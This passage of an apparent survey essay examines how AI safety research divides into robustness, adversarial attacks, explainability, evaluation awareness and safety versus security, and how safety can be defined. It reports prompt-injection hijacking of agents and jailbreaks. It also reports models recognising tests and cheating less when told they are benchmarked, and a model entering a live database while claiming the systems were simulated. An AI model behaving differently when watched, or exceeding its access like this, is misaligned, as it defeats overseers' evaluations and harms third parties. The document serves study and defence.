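In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or refuses. Anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier that never needs to refuse:

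1. Run the detector on the altered image x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker moved x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The search must find an image, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂ and therefore within ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. So the new classifier withstands every attack up to ε/2.

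Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector refuses any input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2, so it may refuse some unaltered images too.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped copies but can correct only one.

The search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network, so this classifier is unusable in practice. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data rather than computing power seem to limit robust classification. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR-10 but does worse on new ones. It is not known whether unlimited computing power at classification time would help. If it wouldn't, a very good detector would be as surprising as a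 very good classifier.

Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. For example, the reported results for Lee and colleagues' detector implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy against changes of 10/255 per pixel, when the best classifier had 59%. Another paper claimed success against changes larger than the average distance from a handwritten digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have swapped one digit for another. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of the detectors.

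Certified defences fit the theorem closely. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255.

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't, and text has no obvious distance under which small changes preserve meaning. The theorem also doesn't show that OOD detection is as hard as classification in general. A selfie sent to a food classifier isn't a slightly altered picture of noodles, so there is no correct label to recover. The theorem connects detecting an attack with classifying the attacked input correctly, so researchers working on one have a reason to check their results against the other.

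### Fragile features

The second result connects attacks with explainability. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many attacks work by changing patterns that help a network classify ordinary pictures.

They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number. For a task with two answers, y = 1 and y = −1, they compare two quantities:

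usefulness = E_P[y × g(x)]

usefulness under attack = E_P[min over δ in S of y × g(x + δ)]

A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive but its usefulness under attack is negative. For example, a faint texture might have a usefulness of 0.5. If an attacker can always shift it by 0.7 in the wrong direction, its usefulness under attack is −0.2, so on average it points to the wrong answer.

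To test whether such features exist in real data, the researchers slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network would assign it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. These labels would look like nonsense to a person, who might see a cat labelled "ship". A new network trained on this data still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

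In a stricter version, every class had one fixed wrong label. All the cats might be labeled "deer", for example. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call real cats deer and get almost everything wrong, but the trained network scored 43.7%. The tiny changes must have carried information about real cats and deer, and the network must have used it despite the misleading shapes.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objects that the alterations can also contain faint traces of robust features. In the first experiment, which used random labels, Goh attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to these traces. This weakens the evidence from that experiment but not from the second, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

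A stronger objection comes from Nakkiran (2019), who built attacks that fool one network but not ten others. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on their target. On a newly trained network they succeeded only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary PGD attacks succeeded 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new attacks, the new network classified 2.5% of real test images correctly. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran calls such examples bugs because they exploit quirks of one network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never claimed otherwise, and that repairing the quirks would leave the fragile features in place.

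Later work suggests that the mixture depends on the strength of the attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared how four other networks processed each image before and after an attack. With changes of 1/255, about 64% of successful attacks hardly affected the other networks. With changes of 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect, which means nearly all the attacks altered features that the networks shared.

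It is less clear whether those features should be called features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried four ways of training on CIFAR-10, three of which learn without labels. In the worst case, images with only robust features gave 79% of the accuracy of ordinary images, and images with only fragile features gave 31%. The researchers regard the fragile features as shortcuts, which would make them similar to the marks that identified a hospital in the X-ray study.

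If an ordinary network recognises a dog partly by patterns that people can't perceive, an explanation that highlights only the ears and tail leaves out part of the reason. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. A network trained to resist attacks relies less on those patterns, so a faithful explanation of it is more likely to make sense to people. But that explanation isn't a reliable guide to the ordinary network a company may already be using.

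The conclusion depends on what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a cat's whiskers. People could understand an explanation that mentioned whiskers. But Nakkiran's quirks may play no part in classifying an ordinary picture, so a faithful explanation of that picture could omit them and give no warning of the attack.

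*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples are caused by superposition, which interpretability researchers were already studying. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap slightly. The interference is small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. In small artificial networks, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from a real image network was only indirect. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activations better after adversarial training. This falls well short of showing that superposition is the main cause, but it makes the link between interpretability and adversarial robustness testable.

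### Three cases under every heading

A single failure can also be relevant to all the subfields. Each can help with the cases below, though some help much more than others.

| | X-ray program at a new hospital | Agent misled by a web page | Model that recognises a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Train for the worst hospital instead of the average one | Keep the agent on its task when pages contain stray instructions | Keep behaviour the same in tests and in use |
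| Adversarial attacks | Search for small marks that change the diagnosis | Specify where an attacker can write, then attack the finished defence | Search for cues that change the behaviour |
| OOD detection | Flag images from an unfamiliar scanner | Flag suspicious text before the agent acts on it | Measure how easily a model can separate tests from real use |
| Explainability | Check whether the diagnosis depends on the hospital | Check whether the agent took the page's text for its user's request | Look for recognition that the model doesn't mention |
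| Failure analysis | Decide who checks the reports, and when | Limit what a misled agent can do | Find decisions that depend on the test alone |

Robustness research offers the most direct remedy for the X-ray program. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection helps if the scanner is new, but if the hospital just has fewer pneumonia patients, every image may look familiar and the detector won't flag any of them. A search for worst-case inputs could reveal that a mark in the corner of an image changes the diagnosis, which is useful to know even if nobody is attacking the hospital.

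The web-page case starts with an attacker, but an agent could also follow a harmless instruction that the page's author meant for somebody else. Prompt injection needn't look unusual, so OOD detection is a weak defence. Failure analysis offers a more dependable one, which is to limit what the agent can access. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty the account, even if a page misleads it. The companion to Casper and Mindermann's report lists "least privilege" first among its ten principles for managing agents.

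### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It reverses the usual arrangement in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, because the model does the detecting and developers want it to fail to detect the test.

Many models can now tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 records came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best within each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported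 in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not wonder unprompted whether it is being tested, and may not act on that recognition. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise tests when asked, and their records of real use came from public sources that may differ from a company's traffic. The style of the model that produced a record also affected the answers.

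There is less evidence about behaviour, but it is growing. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found so much awareness of being tested in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment, according to Casper and Mindermann. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task.

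Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company said little about how the choices changed, which matters because the bias can go either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more once researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, but Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting they were simulated. A developer who assumes models always behave better in tests could therefore misread the results.

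Suppressing evaluation awareness as a whole may not solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of it across 37 open models and found that only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that different ways of thinking about a test had different effects on behaviour, and recommended reporting each separately.

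Developers need models that behave the same whether or not they believe they are being tested, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. This is a robustness property, but the condition that changes is the model's own belief, so measuring it may require interpretability. It also fits badly into a division between chance and attackers. The difference between test and use is usually accidental, but a model that exploits it could defeat a test much as an attacker defeats a defence.

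### Natural divisions, labour or history

The strongest argument for natural divisions is that average and worst-case performance differ, whatever the subfields are called. An attacker also responds to a defence, while a new scanner doesn't. But these differences give only one or two boundaries, which divide work within a subfield as often as they separate one subfield from another.

Division of labour explains more of the separation between subfields. Someone who studies how a hospital handles warnings needs different training from someone who studies a model's activations, even if both are investigating the same missed case of pneumonia. Tramèr's theorem challenges this view because it shows that detection and classification are nearly equivalent in principle. It also supports the view, because turning one into the other takes an infeasible amount of computation, so a practical detector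 is still worth building. Tramèr leaves open whether researchers should keep studying both.

Many details of how the subfields are divided are historical accidents, such as the separate names for open-set recognition and OOD detection. The *Slightly Aspirational AGI Safety research landscape* puts jailbreaks under robustness and attacks on language-model applications under security, although the same person might use both on the same day. These accidents can be harmful, as when implausible claims about detectors survived partly because few people compared them with what was known about classifiers.

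On balance, the boundaries between subfields mostly divide labour, and they reflect one real difference in standards and several habits. They are a sensible way to organise training and expertise, but a poor basis for deciding whether a piece of work is safety research.

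## Safety and security

Safety traditionally means protection from unintended harm, and security means protection from deliberate attack. Older industries separate the two more firmly than AI researchers separate any of the subfields of technical AI safety. In aviation, safety staff enforce maintenance standards and flying procedures, while security staff screen passengers and strengthen cockpit doors.

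Safety and security can need different tools even when the damage looks the same. Suppose someone sends the numbers 2, 5, 1 and adds their total, 8, as a check. If noise on the line turns the 5 into a 7, the total no longer matches and the receiver notices. An attacker who changes the 5 to a 7 can also change the total to 10. To stop the attacker, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses a similar comparison to argue that AI needs the same division.

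### Definitions for AI

Lin and colleagues define an AI system as safe if it avoids unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define it as secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A secure system protects secrets (confidentiality), prevents unauthorised changes to what it does (integrity) and keeps working (availability). A security problem requires something of value, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a weakness the adversary can use.

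It is a safety problem if an X-ray program makes a mistake because of a blemish in the image, and a security problem if someone corrupts its training data to skew the diagnoses. The definitions split robustness, with distribution shift under safety and adversarial examples under security. Safety also includes explainability and the most extreme risks, such as a misaligned AI system that threatens human survival.

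In their survey of agentic AI, Qi and colleagues adopt both definitions word for word but organise their chapters differently. They group safety with robustness and security with privacy because the two topics in each pair share defences. They therefore put adversarial training under safety and robustness, although its purpose is to stop attackers, and prompt injection under both headings.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only attacks, leaving out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three of the goals are to violate availability, integrity or privacy, which roughly match Lin and colleagues' three properties.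 For generative systems, such as chatbots, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which an attacker gets around the restrictions on what a system may produce. Prompt injection appears under all four goals.

### Four hard cases

| Case | Victims | Who intends the harm | Lin and colleagues' category | NIST's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user extracts dangerous instructions from a model | Third parties, if someone acts on the instructions | The user | Security, if the user had to defeat a safeguard | Misuse |
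| An attacker hijacks another person's agent | The agent's user, sometimes outsiders | The attacker | Security | Availability, integrity or privacy |
| A thief takes a model's weights | The developer, and later perhaps anyone | The thief | Security | Privacy, if the thief reconstructs the model by querying it |
| A misaligned model works against its developer | The developer or outsiders | No person, though perhaps the model | Safety | Out of scope |

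A hijacked agent is the easiest case to classify as an attack rather than an accident, because the attacker, the victim and the system are clearly separate. Qi and colleagues' survey describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a specially written email trigger a leak of sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

Jailbreaks that extract dangerous instructions are harder to classify, because the attacker is also the customer and the system may not be harmed. Some critics don't think these jailbreaks matter much, since models' bomb-making advice tends to be naive and impractical. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, answer that breaking a safeguard the system is supposed to have is a security failure, even if the resulting advice is useless. Studying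 such failures now also prepares developers for models whose advice would work. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that any particular jailbreak has endangered anyone.

Now suppose that the model has no safeguards and simply answers the same question. Nobody has attacked its data, algorithms or operations, so the definition of security doesn't apply. The definition of safety applies only if "unintended" means unintended by the developer, because the user intends the harm. Lin and colleagues put avoiding inherently harmful instructions under safety and jailbreaking under security, so the same answer causing the same harm changes category depending on whether the user needed a jailbreak to get it.

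Theft of a model's weights is clearly a security problem, but it can happen without the model making a mistake. The closest entry in NIST's taxonomy is model extraction, which usually means reconstructing a model from its answers, whereas copying the file from a company's server is ordinary computer crime. The theft first harms the developer, who loses valuable property, and may later harm other people, because a thief can run the model without the company's filters and train away its refusals. Many of the model's safeguards therefore depend on the engineers who protect its weights, though they may know nothing about how the model behaves.

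Misaligned models are the hardest case for a definition based on intent. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders as adversaries, all of them people or groups of people. A model with the wrong objective counts as a safety problem, however cleverly it pursues that objective. NIST's taxonomy includes "misaligned outputs", but as something an attacker causes.

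During a test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 entered a security company's live database, though no human attacker had directed it there. For the company, this was still an intrusion, and the same defences would have applied against a person. For the developer, a misaligned model is much like a malicious insider because it already has access to the developer's systems. Engineers can restrict a model's access without settling whether it has intentions.

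Qi, Huang and colleagues offer another way to distinguish the two, based on what needs protecting. Safety protects the world from the system, and security protects the system from attackers. This gives the same answer as the test of intent when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian by mistake (safety) or a hacker steals training data (security). The two tests give different answers for the dangerous instructions, where the harm is deliberate but falls on the outside world. Qi, Huang and colleagues don't try to settle which test is right, but they want anyone who manages AI risks to cover both sets of objectives explicitly, whatever the labels.

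### The case for keeping them apart

Accidents and attacks require different evidence. Accidental faults occur at fairly stable rates, so developers with enough data can estimate how often they will happen. If ordinary use triggers a fault once in a million requests, a service that handles a million requests a day will have about one fault a day, which its developers might reasonably accept. But an attacker who discovers the trigger can cause the fault on every attempt, and the earlier rate is then almost useless for estimating the risk.

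The standard of proof also differs, because one successful attack can disprove a claim that a defence is secure, whereas accidents can be rare even if one has occurred. People who confuse these standards may reject useful protections. A filter that determined attackers can bypass may still stop most of the harmful answers that ordinary users would receive by accident. Qi, Huang and colleagues point out that critics sometimes dismiss such measures entirely because they fail under attack.

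Safety and security also have their own experts and standards. NIST's AI risk management framework treats them as separate characteristics. It recommends practice in transport and healthcare as a guide for safety, and NIST's cybersecurity framework for security. When an organisation uses one word for both, it can easily neglect one of them. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk-management rules for medical devices, but in 2014 it still had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to do so.

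Qi, Huang and colleagues also searched the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. These word counts are weaker evidence, because a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security".

Secrecy is another reason to distinguish safety from security. The US found it easier to share nuclear safety technology with other countries than nuclear security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own defences. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), so negotiators had to spell out which they meant. An international agreement on "AI safety" could be misunderstood in the same way.

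### The case for joining them

Attackers can exploit accidental faults. The X-ray program's reliance on a mark in the corner of the image can cause accidents, and someone who wants a false diagnosis can add the mark on purpose. Removing this reliance solves both problems.

Funding rules can still separate safety research from security research. The US National Science Foundation's (NSF) programme on safe learning systems excluded research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", while DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded defences against attacks by adversaries through its own programme. A proposal to stop the X-ray program relying on corner marks could therefore have qualified for the NSF programme if it was about hospitals, but not if it was about fraudsters.

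Many defences for agents work whether the agent is making a mistake, following a hijacker's instructions or pursuing a wrong goal. Qi and colleagues' survey recommends two of them, limited permissions and isolated test environments, in both its safety chapter and its security chapter. Safety mechanisms need protection too. Lin and colleagues compare an AI system's emergency shutdown to a building's sprinklers, which are no use if an intruder can turn them off.

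The shared need for worst-case reasoning is probably the strongest argument for joining safety and security research, and it gets stronger as models improve. If a model can search for gaps in its restrictions, developers can't rely on the past frequency of failures to predict future ones. Safety researchers who study such models need to assume, as security researchers do, that any gap will be found.

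Safety and security have different aims, even when they are treated as one field. Information that helps engineers debug a model can also help attackers, and adversarial training can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A team that combines both into a single "safety" score might not notice that its defenses against attackers had caused more accidents.

The distinction is therefore useful for planning tests and choosing people to run them, but much less useful for deciding what counts as safety research. If only unintended harm counted, studying how a misaligned model might release dangerous instructions would be safety research, but studying how a user might extract the same instructions would not.

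### The renaming of the institutes

The title page of NIST's March 2025 taxonomy lists staff of the U.S. AI Safety Institute alongside staff of the U.K. AI Security Institute. The U.K. had renamed its institute a month earlier, and the U.S. renamed its own in June.

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to work on issues such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory on the risks of the most capable models.

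Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement ten days later, recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that other parts of the department dealt with bias and discrimination. He still included risks from "the models themselves" among the institute's concerns, along with misuse by criminals and hostile states. By the official account, then, the institute's remit lost almost nothing. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the change as a turn towards defence and national security, and the new partnerships give that reading some support.

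"Security" in the institute's name refers to protecting the country and its citizens, for instance from someone who uses a chatbot to develop a chemical weapon. This differs from Lin and colleagues' definition. Qi, Huang and colleagues would class preventing that harm as a safety objective, because it protects the outside world rather than the AI system.

The United States went further on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. CAISI's tasks included developing voluntary security standards for AI systems and testing for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look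 for backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

Lutnick didn't list any research that would stop, so people disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the new name marked a move from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie saw the core mission continuing under a new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The weapons and cyber tests support MacKenzie's view. Carvao's argument is stronger on priorities, because the statement didn't mention accidents or misaligned models, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports a wider push to move NIST's AI work away from evaluating existential risk.

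Some of the missing subjects returned as security issues. CAISI's public consultation on the security of AI agents, which closed in March 2026, covered misaligned objectives as well as prompt injection. CAISI also launched an agent standards programme, which NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes as a way to help agents work securely for their users. In May it agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

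The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order renamed AI "super intelligence" across the federal government. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order. The centre's tasks are nearly unchanged, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, and a post about models that cheat on tests of agents. Such cheating needs no attacker, so Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem.

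The British institute also still studies what models do on their own, as its report of Mythos 5's actions on the live internet showed.

In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Without publications, outsiders can't easily check how much of the centre's work now concerns accidents and how much concerns attacks.

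## Definitions by harm, by catastrophe and by engineering method

Some of what people call AI safety research concerns neither accidents nor attacks, so a definition of the whole field needs another basis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions. Under the Safety Conception, a project is AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and use of AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems, such as human extinction. Under the Engineering Conception, work belongs to the field to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI.

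*What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* suggests that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked about it, but that researchers often talk and act as if they held one of the others. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defines the field as work to prevent accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

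### The argument for the Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's method is conceptual engineering, which asks which concept it would be best to have instead of how people currently use a word. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The best concept of AI safety is the one that best explains why the field's standard examples belong together, and that does most to reduce harm from AI.
2. The standard examples have in common that they aim to prevent or reduce such harm.
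3. Any narrower definition leaves out some of them, and any wider one lets in work that has nothing to unite it with the rest.
4. A research community reduces harm most effectively if it chooses projects and expert advisers purely by how much they can be expected to reduce harm.
5. The Safety Conception leads a community to choose in this way, and narrower definitions don't.
6. So the Safety Conception is the best concept of AI safety.

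The claim that a shared aim unites the field starts from how varied the research is. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power and an engineer who builds an anomaly detector have little in common except that aim. Defining the field by catastrophe would leave out much of the engineer's work, which deals with existing systems and everyday errors, and defining it by engineering method would leave out the philosopher's work.

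Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think that separating catastrophic harms from ordinary ones hides their shared causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it was trained on. They conclude that researchers on both kinds of harm should publish in the same places, and that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

The claim that choosing by merit works best is close to true by definition. If people estimate correctly how much harm each project will prevent, no other rule can beat choosing the projects that prevent the most. The argument is weak where it moves from defining a field to choosing projects, because a definition settles which projects belong to the field but not which of them get funded. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities, one for each conception, and stipulate that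 the first ranks projects by merit while the other two rank them by merit within a restricted range. That stipulation guarantees that the first comes out ahead. A fairer comparison would look at what real funders do under each label, given their limited knowledge and their habits, but the paper does not include one.

### The case for catastrophe

Supporters of the Catastrophic Conception start from how severe the harm could be. The Statement on AI Risk, signed by hundreds of experts and quoted in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction would also leave nobody to learn from what went wrong, whereas engineers made flying safer by studying crashes.

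Proponents of a narrow definition can also appeal to history. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about existential risk from AI with general abilities, and treats *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the paper that turned their concerns into a technical agenda. But *Concrete Problems* is poor support for a narrow definition, because it covers accidents of every size and notes that public discussions often used "AI safety" in that broad sense.

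A better argument is that work on preventing the worst outcomes is neglected. In a 2020 forum post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch points out that companies can't sell products that fail in changing conditions, so they will pay for robustness research whether or not it is called safety research. Nobody has a comparable commercial reason to prevent the worst outcomes. In a later series of posts on "Pragmatic AI Safety", Hendrycks and a co-author counted only a handful of people working on how to keep models from seeking power, but numerous researchers working on adversarial robustness. Those counts are several years old, but companies still have the same incentive.

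Critch also scored research areas for their helpfulness to existential safety. The scores are, in Critch's words, entirely subjective, and they don't fall where one might expect:

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 |

Critch rates fairness research highly because he thinks it shows that companies can meet public demands on their technology, which makes it harder for them to dismiss later demands as impossible. So someone who cares only about extinction may still have reason to support work on bias. This supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's emphasis on the connections between work on bias and work on extinction, but it weakens their complaint that a focus on catastrophe must push work on bias aside.

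Critch wants to keep "AI safety" as a broad term for everything from self-driving cars to superintelligence, and the post uses "existential safety" for the extreme case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their argument applies to any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name.

The remaining argument is that a broad label dilutes scarce effort. After the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the technology journalist Reed Albergotti compared AI safety to the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, and asked readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their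 jobs. The article also quotes Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund, who called it absurd to use one term for threats to civilisation and for the question of who appears in computer-generated pictures of car mechanics.

### The case for engineering

An advantage of the Engineering Conception is that other industries have used its methods for decades. Its best-developed defence comes from people who think AI researchers look for safety in the wrong place.

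*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that safety is a property of a whole system in use, including the people and the rules they follow, while reliability can belong to a single component. A highly reliable component can still be unsafe to use, since a face-recognition program that never makes a mistake can help someone persecute a minority more efficiently. A system can also be safe when one of its components is unreliable. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe therefore objects to the definition of a system in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* because it covers models, filters and interfaces but not the user.

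Raji and Dobbe (2024) make a similar point with real cases in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They examine how well three of the five problems from the 2016 agenda each describe something that went wrong.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators had behaved on earlier trips, but they rarely did, and federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the vocabulary of AI safety the crash looks like a case of absent supervision, but Uber already had the remedy this suggests, a mechanism for supervising the operator. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver trusted the Autopilot system too much to take over from it, and the car's way of checking that drivers were paying attention didn't work well. A researcher might still call the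 system safely interruptible, because the driver could have taken over at any moment.

The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the program was trained on guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe add that doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after regulators approved a new cancer drug in 2018. They say the approval followed results from 55 patients, and that the four with lung cancer were too few to change the program's advice. They present this as a reason the project closed, which can't be right, since the report they cite on its closure is from 2017. The example still shows that the program could not adapt to new evidence from a few patients as doctors did.

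Their remaining example is the privacy lawsuit Netflix faced for exposing customers' records in a contest to improve its recommendations. The harm came from a decision about how to build the system, not from anything the finished model did.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice as well as flaws in a design, test their list of problems against real cases, and consult the people a system affects as well as its designers. The paper's few selected cases can't show how often accidents have organisational causes. But in the two crashes the relevant safety mechanism existed, and research on it alone would have missed why it failed.

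Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the Engineering Conception excludes philosophy and proposals for regulation. Dobbe wasn't responding to them, but offers an answer on regulation. System safety, as its pioneer Nancy Leveson describes it, covers management, the law, political processes and public opinion, so it includes regulation.

But Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that if safety engineering has no distinctive methods, and anything that reduces harm counts, then the Engineering Conception is the same as the Safety Conception. To remain a rival, the Engineering Conception needs a further requirement, most plausibly that an analyst begin with a particular system in a particular setting and work out which losses it could cause. That requirement would exclude much abstract argument about superintelligence, though perhaps less than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suppose, since asking whether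 capable agents would tend to seek power is a way of identifying a hazard. It also fits general-purpose models badly, because they have no particular setting. Dobbe accepts this and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Critical services may well do better with simpler systems, but people already use general-purpose ones, so researchers still need to study the harm they do.

The UK had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models when Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, that the prevailing technical agenda couldn't answer the critical questions. They call for a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the institutions and people around it. This is close to Dobbe's method, but their scope is closer to the Safety Conception's. They include human rights, social justice and democracy among the values at risk, in a passage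 that Fearnley and Habli (2025) quote in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*.

### What it means to aim at reducing harm

The Safety Conception depends on the words "aimed at", whose meaning Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave open. The words could refer to the researcher's motive, the purpose stated in the paper, the project's effects, or what the project is designed to do.

Defining safety research by motive gives odd results, as the example of two people running the same interpretability experiment showed. It also conflicts with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own objection to the Catastrophic Conception. They argue that under it, two papers could report similar experiments and only the one that mentioned future systems would count, although the mention adds nothing to the research. The same objection applies to a Safety Conception that depends on researchers' private hopes.

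Defining safety research by its stated purpose works no better. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of about 69,000 papers from ten conferences, and found 2,182 in which AI safety was a main concern. Of these, 37% didn't frame their subject as a harm. A rule based on the purpose stated in abstracts would therefore exclude more than a third of the papers that most people would expect it to include, although abstracts are short and authors may take the harm for granted.

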